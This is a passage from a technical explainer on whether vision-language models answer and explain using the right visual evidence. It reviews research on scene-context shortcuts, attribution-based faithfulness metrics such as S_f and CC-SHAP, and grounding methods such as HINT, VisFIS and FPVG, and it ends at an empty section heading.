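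To test whether models used this pattern, Ye and Kovashka replaced tags with pronouns in the correct options and put the question's tag into the wrong ones. For a question about where person 2 was going, "[person2] is going into the store" became "He is going into the store", and a wrong option about person 1 going to the bathroom became one about person 2. One model chose the store before these changes and the bathroom afterward.

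They made such changes to 16,154 questions about a single person and tested four models. Accuracy fell by an average of about five points for answers and six for rationales. On questions about groups, it fell by only about two points for answers and one for rationales, perhaps because annotators were less inclined to list everyone by tag.

In another test, they hid the one word in each option whose removal would most hurt a trained model's performance. The rationales averaged 16 words, but hiding one word lowered accuracy on them by 18 to 34 points. The largest fall was for the same type of model that had selected the words, so the smaller falls are a better guide to how fragile the other models were. Person tags made up 26% of the hidden words, more than any other choice.

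These shortcuts come from the text, not from scene context. Ye and Kovashka pointed out that similar shortcuts could link text and pictures, for example when a picture of a restaurant suggests the word "eating", but their experiments changed only the text. Their results still show that a model can select a convincing rationale without working out why the answer is correct.

### Swapping the objects that should not matter

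*SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes a model's input without editing pixels. Many VQA models of the time received an image as a list of detected objects, each represented by numbers called its features. SwapMix replaces the features of one irrelevant object with those of a similar object from another picture.

To decide which objects were irrelevant, Gupta and colleagues used GQA, a dataset that lists the steps needed to answer each question. For "What color is the statue in front of the trees?", a model has to find the trees, find the statue in front of them and identify its color, so everything else in the picture is context.

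Gupta and colleagues made up to 20 swaps for each irrelevant object. Up to ten changed the object's type, for example from a bus to a car, and up to ten kept the type but changed an attribute, for example from a red bus to a yellow one. A picture with eight irrelevant objects could have up to 160 altered versions. They counted a model's answer as reliant on context if it was correct for the original picture but changed for any of the altered versions.

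By this measure, MCAN, an attention-based model, relied on context for 45.1% of the questions it answered correctly. It answered 70.6% of all questions correctly, but only 38.8% stayed correct through every swap. In one example, replacing a tennis ball with a soccer ball changed the answer about the color of a woman's dress from orange to white.

With 160 chances to change an answer, a probability of less than half a percent per swap would be enough to produce the 45% figure, so it does not mean that context determined 45% of the correct answers. Some of the replacement objects also fit poorly, because the program chose random types when it could not find ten similar ones. Without those random choices, the figure was 40.3%.

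The results also contain evidence that the effect is real. If all questions were equally easy to disturb, doubling the swaps from five to ten should have raised the figure for changes of object type from 32.5% to about 54%, but it rose only to 39.4%. The answers to the same questions therefore tended to change repeatedly, as expected if those answers depended on context and the other answers did not.

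Gupta and colleagues suspected that models use context to make up for poor perception. To test this, they trained versions with "perfect sight", which received human labels for each object and its attributes instead of features from a detector. MCAN's reliance on context fell to 16.4%, and its accuracy rose to 90.3%. This fits the idea that context is useful when the evidence is hard to see. But perfect sight did not remove the problem. In one example, MCAN with perfect sight changed its answer for the color of a pair of shorts from grey to green when a blue signboard in the background became green. This error resembles the one with the yellow bicycle and the bus.

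LXMERT, a model with much more pretraining, seemed far less reliant on context, at 10.1%, but Gupta and colleagues urged caution about this result because the model had seen the test images during pretraining. With perfect sight, LXMERT's figure was 18.9%, slightly worse than MCAN's.

SwapMix can also be used during training, where it swaps irrelevant objects at random so that they no longer help predict the answer. This training reduced the ordinary MCAN's reliance on context from 45.1% to 26.9%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 70.6% to 61.0%.

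### Newer models

These five studies tested models trained on a known dataset, so researchers could search that dataset for correlations. This is impractical for current VLMs, which learn from enormous collections of images and text. Older tests such as Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, also cover only one correlation that researchers chose in advance.

To build SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues therefore started from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions incorrectly. They asked it which of these errors might come from a misleading cue, and people reviewed its suggestions, which left 194 cases. For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or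 more. With ten pictures of each kind, 30 points is a difference of only three pictures, so a few cases may have passed by chance.

| | Ordinary questions | Original pictures with a misleading cue | Generated pictures with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 15.3% | 47.0% |
| o3 | 85.5% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 82.0% | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.6% | 20.2% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 27.4% | 37.4% |
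| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the original pictures is low by design, because those pictures all come from its errors. But the other models also did worse than random guessing. If the pictures had only confused them, they should have scored near chance, so the cues probably led them to the same wrong answers. Such cases may be uncommon in practice. The 124 confirmed cases are about one in 450 of the questions that Yang and colleagues started with, although their strict selection must have missed others. Many of the cases also involve something other than the setting, such as a large object that dominates the picture.

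Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original pictures only from 16% to 25%. Training on the generated pictures was more effective. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, improved from 35% to 78% on misleading cues that had not appeared in its training. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%, the same kind of trade-off that Gupta and colleagues had found.

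Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, tested how context affects whether a model reports an object. They replaced objects in 757 COCO images with others that seldom appear in such scenes, which gave them 1,387 altered images. Suppose a picture shows a person on skis and they replace the person with a bear. They can then ask three kinds of question:

- **Is there an object that was left in place, such as the skis?** A fall in accuracy suggests that the person had helped the model recognize them.
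- **Is there an absent object that often appears with people, such as a backpack?** If accuracy rises after the replacement, the person had probably been prompting false reports of backpacks.
- **Is there a bear?** A model that relies on typical combinations may miss it.

The last two rows of this table come from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the same test to newer open models.

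| | Fall in accuracy for objects left in place | Rise in accuracy for absent objects | Inserted objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 points | 1.5 points | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 points | 0.3 points | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.5 points | 1.2 points | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.1 points | 1.7 points | 11.6% |

The first two effects are mostly small. The number of missed objects is larger but harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, but it also missed 30% of the objects left in place in the original pictures and was right about absent objects 97.6% of the time, so it may simply answer "no" too often. Some inserted objects may also be hard to recognize because the image generator rendered them badly, although Xu and colleagues removed low-quality pictures by hand.

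The 2026 paper also includes a more direct test, with pictures that lack an object but contain things that usually appear with it. Its baseline model wrongly reported the object in 61% of pictures where the researchers had blanked it out and in 65% where they had filled the gap with background. The rate was 56% for unedited pictures chosen because they contained the cues without the object, so flaws in editing cannot explain that result. Further training to suppress these false reports lowered the three rates to between 12% and 23%.

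However, the baseline scores in this paper may be unusually low. It reports 79% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, a common test of whether models can tell if an object is present, while Xu and colleagues reported 86% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

All the models in these two tables are either small or well behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear how often scene context still misleads the best ones.

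### What a changed answer leaves open

These tests measure what affects a model's answer, but none of them compares this with the model's explanation. Suppose MCAN could generate explanations, and its answer changed from grey to green after the signboard became green. It might write "the shorts are green because the fabric looks green" or "there is a lot of green in the picture, so the shorts are probably green." The second explanation would be much closer to what happened, but SwapMix would give the model the same score either way because it records only the change in the answer.

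A stable answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. A model could recognize a surfboard by its shape, and so keep its answer when the sea is removed from the image, but still write that it relied on the waves. Tests that check only the model's answers would not detect this error.

VCR does include rationales, but the model chooses one after it has been given the correct answer, even if its own answer was different. Its choice therefore cannot show how it reached its own answer. Yang and colleagues raised a similar objection to MM-SpuBench, a test in which models choose the best feature for identifying an object in a picture. A model may choose a misleading feature in its reply even though it used the right one to recognize the object.

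Yang and colleagues' experiments show another reason not to treat a mention of a cue as proof that the model relied on it. In one version of the test, they told models to describe any potentially misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42%. When this works, the model mentions the cue as a step toward answering without it. To judge such a response, researchers would have to remove the cue from that picture and see whether the answer changes.

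## From 2018: comparing what drove the answer with what drove the explanation

Researchers can also measure which parts of a picture affect a model's explanation, and compare them with the parts that affect its answer. If the explanation is faithful, the two should largely match. They would not match if the sea led the model to answer "surfboard" but the board led it to explain "he is holding a board".

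This comparison requires attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Wu and Mooney built a VQA system around this comparison in 2018 and used attributions both to train its explanations and to evaluate them.

### An explainer that receives what the answerer used

PJ-X could base its explanation on things in the picture that its answering part had ignored. Wu and Mooney's system makes this harder:

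1. A segmentation program outlines up to about 80 objects in the picture and represents each one by a list of 2,048 numbers, its features.
2. The answering module, a modified version of UpDown, gives each object an attention weight that depends on the question. It uses the weighted features to choose an answer.
3. The explanation module receives these weighted features, combined with the question and the answer. If the answering module gave an object almost no weight, little of that object reaches the explanation module.
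4. The explanation module writes a sentence word by word. For each word, it estimates how far to rely on the picture and how far on the sentence so far.

Wu and Mooney trained the answering module first and then kept it fixed, so learning to explain could not change how the system answered. The explanations can still be unfaithful, because the explanation module can favor objects that mattered little to the answer, as long as they kept some weight, and it can produce a likely sentence from the answer alone.

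### Measuring agreement

To check for this, Wu and Mooney used Grad-CAM, an attribution method based on gradients. A gradient indicates how much an output would change if the input changed slightly. Grad-CAM combines the gradients with the features to estimate each object's contribution. Wu and Mooney computed one list of contributions for the predicted answer and another for the explanation as a whole. Their faithfulness score, S_f, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

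S_f = (a · e) / (|a| |e|)

Here a is the list of each object's contribution to the answer, and e is the list of each object's contribution to the explanation. The dot product a · e is the sum of the products of each object's two contributions. The score is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if no object contributes to both.

Suppose Model B, which answers "surfboard" whenever the sea is in view, had an explanation module. The table gives invented contributions for a picture with three objects.

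| | Board | Sea | Man | S_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "surfboard" | 1 | 8 | 2 | |
| "He is holding a board" | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| "There are waves behind him" | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.99 |

For the first explanation, the products add up to 1×8 + 8×1 + 2×2 = 20. Each list has length √(1² + 8² + 2²) = √69, so S_f is 20/69, or 0.29. For the second explanation, which depends on the sea, the products add up to 68, so S_f is 68/69, or 0.99.

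### Filtering the human explanations

Wu and Mooney took their training sentences from VQA-X. During training, their system computes S_f for each human explanation, using the probability that the explanation module currently gives that sentence, and skips the explanation if the score is too low. In their example, the answering module focuses on a surfer, so the system keeps an explanation tied to the surfer and rejects one tied mainly to the waves. With Model B as the answering module, the same rule should keep the explanation tied to the waves and reject the one tied to the surfer.

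The system also skips every question that the answering module gets wrong, because VQA-X explains only correct answers. For the explanations that remain, training adds a penalty of 1 − S_f, which pushes the explanation module to depend on the same objects that the answer depends on.

The threshold for S_f was 0.3, but the published formula multiplies this by max(0.02 × it, 1), where "it" appears to count training steps. The threshold would then exceed 1 after about 167 steps and reject everything. "Max" is probably a misprint for "min", which would raise the threshold gradually to 0.3 over the first 50 steps. Ambsdorf, who later built on this work, was also unsure what the term was for.

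In the last round of training, the system could not match about 30% of the human explanations to objects similar to those that drove the answer. Wu and Mooney point out that the explanation module may have failed to learn which objects some sentences refer to, so the figure does not mean that all of these explanations gave reasons the model had not used.

They also found few scores between 0.1 and 0.6 and took this as a sign of a clear boundary between faithful and unfaithful explanations. The training may have helped create that boundary, since it raises only the scores already above the threshold.

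About 15,000 of the 29,000 explanations passed the filter. Wu and Mooney compared training on these with training on 15,000 chosen at random.

| Training explanations | Mean S_f | LIME score | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.601 | 83.4 |
| Filtered | 0.45 | 0.651 | 85.1 |
| Filtered, with the added penalty | 0.56 | 0.705 | 86.7 |

The rise in S_f is weak evidence by itself, because the system was trained to increase that score. Anything that made the two Grad-CAM lists more alike would have raised it. The LIME score is a better check because LIME estimates contributions by hiding parts of the input instead of using gradients. Wu and Mooney made 256 altered versions of each example, hiding each object with a probability of 0.4, and fitted a simple linear model to the effect on the answer. They took the most influential objects (two, for the scores in the table) and measured how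 closely their features matched those of the objects linked to nouns in the explanation.

This score also rose, so the training probably did more than exploit a quirk of Grad-CAM. But 0.705 is hard to judge because Wu and Mooney give no score for randomly chosen objects. Two different people in a picture may have similar features, so an explanation can get partial credit for the wrong person. An explanation linked to more objects also has more chances of a match.

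The filter seems to have done little harm to the CIDEr score, which measures resemblance to human explanations. Training on all 29,000 explanations without the filter scored slightly higher, at 88.8. But when Kayser and colleagues rebuilt the system for *e-ViL*, they could not reproduce its advantage over PJ-X. People rated its VQA-X explanations at 63.2 out of 100, against 65.4 for PJ-X. These ratings measure plausibility, so they are not evidence against the claim that the system's explanations were more faithful.

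### The same comparison on e-UG

Ambsdorf applied the idea to e-UG's separate answering and explanation networks. He replaced Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A single gradient can mislead when a feature has already made the network nearly certain, because a small change to that feature then makes no difference, even though the feature decided the answer.

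He computed separate cosines for the image and the text and rescaled each to a range of 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relationship. Besides VQA-X, he used e-SNLI-VE, in which a model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

The explanation network in e-UG normally receives features from the answering network, along with the question and the answer as text. Ambsdorf expected that removing the text would force the explanation to depend on the same things as the answer, and so raise the scores. He expected the lowest scores from a version that received only the text.

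| The explanation network receives | VQA-X image | VQA-X text | e-SNLI-VE image | e-SNLI-VE text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Features and answer | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Features and question | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Features only | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Question and answer only | – | 0.60 | – | 0.45 |

(In e-SNLI-VE, the sentence that the model judges takes the place of the question.)

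The results matched his expectations only for the text of e-SNLI-VE. On VQA-X, the version without the answering network's features had a text score of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the version that received only those features. Evidently, two networks can depend on the same words even if neither has information about how the other works.

The image scores are more worrying for anyone interested in scene context. They stay close to 0.5, so on average the regions that drove the explanation were almost unrelated to those that drove the answer. Ambsdorf's less damaging interpretation is that many words in an explanation, such as articles and prepositions, do not depend on the picture, so their attributions may add noise to the comparison. On e-SNLI-VE, the image also contributed little to the answers, so there may have been little to compare.

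He tried two further measures. One removes the parts of the input that mattered most to the explanation and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. The other keeps only those parts. If the answer and explanation depend on the same parts, the first change should lower the confidence a lot and the second only a little. All three measures are meant to capture the same property, but across individual examples, both new measures had correlations below 0.2 with the similarity score. An explanation that looks faithful by one measure may therefore look unfaithful by another.

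### CC-SHAP and current types of model

Later VLMs use a single language model to write both the answer and the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a measure for text models that do the same, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), and extended it to images in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (2025).

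CC-SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. The Shapley value of a part of the input is the average change in an output's probability when that part is added to different combinations of the other parts. Suppose the answer "surfboard" has a probability of 0.1 with both the sea and the board hidden, 0.7 with only the sea visible, 0.3 with only the board visible and 0.8 with both visible. Adding the sea raises the probability by 0.6 if the board is hidden and by 0.5 if it is visible, so the sea's value is the average, 0.55. Adding the board raises it by 0.2 if the sea is hidden and by 0.1 if it is visible, so the board's value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

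Dozens of words and image patches form too many combinations to test them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank tested a random sample. They computed values for every word the model wrote, rescaled these to make the words comparable, and averaged them over the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine between the resulting list and the list for the answer, and ranges from −1 to 1.

Each example took between 7 and 25 minutes on a data-center processor, so the tests covered only 100 examples per dataset. The table shows the results on VQA questions for four open models from 2023 and 2024. The image share is the proportion of all contributions that came from the picture. The explanations are post hoc except in the last column.

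| | Correct answers | Image share, answer | Image share, explanation | CC-SHAP | CC-SHAP, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 13% | 37% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 3% | 31% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 11% | 16% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 15% | 17% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

All four models relied more on the picture when they explained than when they answered. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the picture so little to answer and then turn to it to explain a decision it has already made. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's image share rose from 3% to 31%, which looks a lot like justification after the fact. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest and most accurate of the four, had the smallest gap and the highest CC-SHAP. But its CC-SHAP averaged only 0.12 when the task was to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one, and the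 other three models averaged just below zero.

The gap may also have a more innocent cause, since a one-word answer may need only one fact from the picture, while a sentence of explanation usually describes more of it. The large contribution of the text is also unsurprising, because no model can answer a question whose key words are hidden.

CC-SHAP is also less informative about images than it seems, because it combines words and image patches in one cosine similarity, and the words dominate. Suppose the text and the image have the same number of parts, and the parts within each contribute equally. With mPLUG-Owl3's image shares, perfect agreement over the words would then contribute about 0.97 to the score, and perfect agreement over the image only 0.03. Real contributions are less even, but a model could still get a high score while using different image regions to answer and to explain.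 Ambsdorf's separate image score is more useful for detecting this.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the other available tests measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might use separate internal mechanisms to answer and to explain. The explanation could then match the answer without describing how the model reached it. Results also vary widely between tests. On the same dataset, the share of explanations from one version of Llama 2 that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

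The seaside example shows why agreement is not sufficient. In the table for Model B, the sentence "he is holding a board" scored 0.29 because it depended on the board. But suppose the explanation module had learned that people usually mention a board when describing seaside pictures, and wrote the sentence because of the sea. Its contributions might then be 2, 8 and 1, the same as for the sentence about waves, and S_f would be 0.99. The sentence would still give the board as the reason. S_f cannot detect this because it measures what produced the sentence, not what it means.

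One of Ambsdorf's examples resembles this case. The model answered "snowboarding" and mentioned snow in its explanation, with an image score of 0.97. Both outputs depended on the snowboarder, especially the board. The snow contributed almost nothing, and Ambsdorf suspects the model mentioned it because snowboards usually appear with snow.

The answer and explanation can also depend on different features of the same object. If a model recognizes a surfboard by its shape but writes "because the board is yellow", both attributions may point to the board. A score for whole objects cannot separate reliance on the board's shape from reliance on its color.

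Ambsdorf accepted that similar attributions do not prove faithfulness in a single case. But he could not see how they would stay similar over a large set of complex tasks unless the explanation network was modeling the answering network, so he conjectured that it must be. Scene context provides a counterexample, because if the sea predicts both the right answer and the annotators' words, each network can learn separately to rely on the sea, and their attributions will agree on thousands of pictures.

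Even a faithful explanation may lack full agreement between what drove it and what drove the answer. "The man in the red shirt is holding a board" may be faithful even if the shirt played no part in the answer, because the sentence mentions the shirt only to identify the man. But the model has to use the shirt to write the sentence, so the agreement score will fall.

### How far to trust the attributions

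All these scores depend on the attributions being accurate. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, first checked this for a text model. They hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words with the highest attributions, retrained the model, and confirmed that it did worse than when they hid random words. They then found that hiding the words most important to the answer also damaged the explanations, and that hiding those most important to the explanation also damaged the answers. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, they regarded such agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

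A related check on a large VLM was less favorable to Grad-CAM. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which proposes a new attribution method, removed image patches starting with those that had the highest attributions. If the attributions are right, the model's original output should quickly become less likely. With up to 30% of the patches removed, the score was 0.78 for Grad-CAM, 0.72 for the model's raw attention weights and 0.62 for the new method, where lower is better. Wu and Mooney had chosen Grad-CAM partly because they considered gradients more faithful than attention. Their model was very different, so Grad-CAM may have worked better on it, but they did not run this kind of check.

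The result can depend heavily on the attribution method and on how similarity is measured. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared attributions for more than 85,000 answers from two text models, with five explanations for each answer. For one model on one dataset, switching from LIME to a gradient method made the explanations less consistent with the answers by average cosine similarity, which fell from 0.08 to 0.02. But it made them much more consistent by average rank correlation, which compares only the order of importance and rose from 0.18 to 0.42.

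The cosine also barely separated good explanations from bad ones. With LIME, the average cosine was 0.077 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.087 for the best, while their rank correlations were 0.05 and 0.32. S_f, Ambsdorf's similarity score and CC-SHAP all use the cosine.

Admoni and colleagues also trained models to prefer explanations whose attributions agreed with those of the answer. The improvement carried over to other subjects but not to other attribution methods. Training a model to agree according to LIME did not improve its agreement according to gradients, which shows the risk of using one score as both the training target and the measure. Wu and Mooney's result is more impressive because they trained with Grad-CAM and still saw an improvement on LIME, though a newer system might not show the same improvement.

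Researchers can test a faithfulness measure if they know in advance which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, arranged this for text models by changing what the models treated as true. One question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An ordinary model answers "two" because it counts the grape and the kiwifruit. A model altered to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers "two", but because it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit. For the altered model, a good measure should give the explanation about countertops a higher score than the one about grapes. Across four kinds of task, all seven measures they tested, including CC-SHAP, often did no better than chance.

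A more direct approach compares the evidence a model names with the evidence its answer needs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does this for ten VLMs on questions with two sets of evidence, only one of which contains the view that annotators marked as supporting the answer. The models state which set they used, then answer again with each set alone to see which one reproduces the original answer. When a model named a single set, it was the annotated one in 283 of 291 cases (97%). When only one set reproduced the answer, it was the annotated one in 152 of 175 cases (87%). The models' statements therefore matched the annotations more often than their answers did. However, the two percentages cover different cases, because the second excludes questions where either set alone reproduced the answer.

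## From 2019: testing and training answers to depend on the right region

If a model answers "surfboard" because of the board, "he is holding a board" correctly describes what it did, even if the sentence comes from a generator that only imitates people. One way to get faithful rationales is therefore to make the model's answers depend on the evidence people would cite.

### Training on human attention

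Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this with UpDown. They used maps from an earlier experiment in which people received a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the VQA data. Their method, HINT, works as follows:

1. Each region found by an object detector gets a human score. This is the average human attention inside the region, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it.
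2. A gradient gives the region's importance to the correct answer in the model.
3. For every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, training adds a penalty equal to the difference between the model's two scores. If people rank the board above the sea but the model gives the board 1 and the sea 8, the penalty is 7.
4. Training keeps the usual penalty for wrong answers, so the model still has to get the answer right.

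The main test was VQA-CP, a rearrangement of VQA v2 in which the common answers differ between the training and test sets. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to "What sport" questions in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set. HINT raised UpDown's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on ordinary VQA v2.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training UpDown's attention weights to match the human maps, but this had no effect on VQA-CP accuracy (39.4%). They argue that the layers after the attention step need not use what the attention selects. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients.

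The HINT paper concluded that its method makes a model "right for the right reasons". On new images, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still a weak match.

### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the human scores, so the model learned to depend on whatever people had ignored. In others, they used random scores. They did the same for SCR, a related method from Wu and Mooney (2019). The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP.

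| Regions favored in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDown) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between training on the right and wrong regions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, meaning that the extra penalty kept the model from fitting the training data so closely. HINT's accuracy on the VQA-CP training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. As the model relied less on which answers were common in training, it did better on a test where other answers were common.

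To check this explanation, they replaced the region penalty with one that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, toward zero. This penalty uses no information about regions, but applying it to 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%.

The results by question type also support them. "No" was the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in training, and "yes" in the test. HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and the version with irrelevant regions raised it to 67.2%. On questions that ask for neither yes or no nor a number, such as "What is the man holding?", HINT raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

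HINT had some effect on which regions mattered. The version with human maps had the lowest share of correct answers whose most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones, but that share was still 70%. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' examples, the question is what a swimmer is doing. The versions trained on irrelevant or random regions correctly answered "surfing", although their most influential regions did not include the swimmer.

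VQA-CP is also a poor test of whether a model relies on scene context. It changes how often each answer goes with each type of question, but pictures of the sea still tend to contain surfboards. A model could therefore do well on it by relying less on the question's wording and more on scene context such as waves.

### VisFIS and its four objectives

In the 2022 paper *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal made random regions a standard control and found a method that passed it. VisFIS adds four objectives to ordinary training. To hide a region, it replaces every number in the region's features with −1. The last column shows UpDown's accuracy on a test with changed answer frequencies when each objective is added on its own. The pictures are from CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

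| Objective | What training rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct answers to the full picture | 36.8% |
| Sufficiency | The correct answer when only the important regions remain | 40.9% |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all answers when only unimportant regions remain | 38.3% |
| Invariance | Importance scores near zero for unimportant regions | 38.9% |
| Plausibility | Importance scores similar to the human ones | 41.6% |
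| All four (VisFIS) | | 43.8% |

In the seaside example, the sufficiency objective would train the model to answer "surfboard" when the sea is hidden. The uncertainty objective would train it not to favor "surfboard" when only the sea is visible. Model B, which relies on the sea for its answer, would do badly on both.

Ying and colleagues also tested VisFIS on ordinary photographs from GQA and VQA-HAT, which contains the human attention maps that HINT used. They again measured accuracy on tests with changed answer frequencies.

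| | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| With HINT's objective | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| With VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| With VisFIS and random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

With random regions, VisFIS did worse than plain UpDown on all three, so its gains come from the human annotations. VisFIS also improved accuracy on the ordinary tests by one to three points, which would not be expected if it only made the model forget its training data.

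These gains did not come from importance maps that were closer to human ones. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the model's map and the human map was 0.29 for plain UpDown and 0.23 for VisFIS. To investigate, Ying and colleagues examined about 4 million individual predictions. They scored each map's plausibility by its correlation with the human map, and its faithfulness by how much the model's confidence changed when they kept or removed the regions the map ranked highest.

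Among the most faithful maps, accuracy rose with plausibility. The model was right about 90% of the time when the map matched the human one perfectly, and about 12.5% of the time when it was as different as possible. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility and accuracy were essentially unrelated, which makes sense because a map that misrepresents the model cannot show whether the model used the right evidence, however sensible the map looks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation. Clear pictures may make it easier for a model both to find the object and to answer correctly.

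VisFIS also made the model behave more as intended when the researchers hid regions. With only the important regions left, its accuracy on CLEVR-XAI was 77%, compared with 49% for plain UpDown. But such measures did not help predict which models would do well when answer frequencies changed. Accuracy on the ordinary test correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the changed test, and adding the measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance left the correlation at 0.85. Ying and colleagues therefore doubted the measures' value for evaluating a model's reasoning. The measures may still be useful for judging a rationale, since they concern which parts of the picture the answer depended on.

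### Removing objects to test an answer

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, turned two of these ideas into a test for individual questions. Their measure, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), compares three answers from the same model: one with all detected objects, one with only the relevant objects, and one with only the irrelevant objects. The model passes on a question if

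answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant).

Suppose the question is "What is the man holding?" and annotators marked the man and the board as relevant. The table shows what might happen with Model A (which uses the object), Model B, and a third model that uses only the question's wording.

| Objects in the input | Model A | Model B | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | surfboard | surfboard | surfboard |
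| Man and board | surfboard | phone | surfboard |
| Sea, sand and gulls | umbrella | surfboard | surfboard |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The last step catches the third model, which would otherwise pass because its answer never changes. The answer does not have to be correct. A model that mistakes a paddle for a surfboard passes if the mistake depends on the paddle.

Reich and colleagues applied the test to about 110,000 GQA questions. On average, the main object detector found 91 objects per picture, of which 5 counted as relevant and 62 as irrelevant. The program left out the rest in the second and third steps because they overlapped with relevant objects too much to count as irrelevant but too little to count as relevant.

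| | Correct with all objects | Correct with irrelevant objects only | Passed FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 58.0% | 44.3% | 25.4% |
| UpDown with HINT | 58.0% | 43.0% | 26.0% |
| UpDown with VisFIS | 60.0% | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0% | 50.2% | 26.4% |
| VLR | 57.4% | 36.0% | 36.2% |

OSCAR+, an extensively pretrained model, was the most accurate but passed the test on only about a quarter of the questions. VLR passed most often. It converts the picture into a list of objects, properties and relations, then searches that list for the answer. VisFIS raised UpDown's result by seven points, while HINT hardly improved it, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues' findings.

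Most failures occurred because the answer stayed the same when the relevant objects were removed. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDown kept its answer for about 78% of questions when shown only the relevant objects, but it passed the full test on only 17.5%. It therefore gave the same answer in all three steps for about 60% of questions.

The relevant objects may still have played a part in those answers. Model A might use the board when it is present and sensibly guess "surfboard" from the sea when the board is missing. It would then fail, even though the board had determined its original answer. Yes-or-no questions pose a similar problem because a model that guesses when the evidence is gone will often repeat its first answer by chance. Annotations can also be incomplete. Reich and colleagues mention a question about a soccer player's jersey for which the annotations may mark only one player.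 If the program removes that player, teammates in the same jersey still show the answer.

Answers that pass FPVG are more likely to be correct when answer frequencies change. On a test with such a change, UpDown gave 77 correct answers for every 100 wrong ones on questions where it passed FPVG, and 43 on questions where it failed. On the ordinary test, the figures were 135 and 111.

### Rewarding a chain of thought for using the right region

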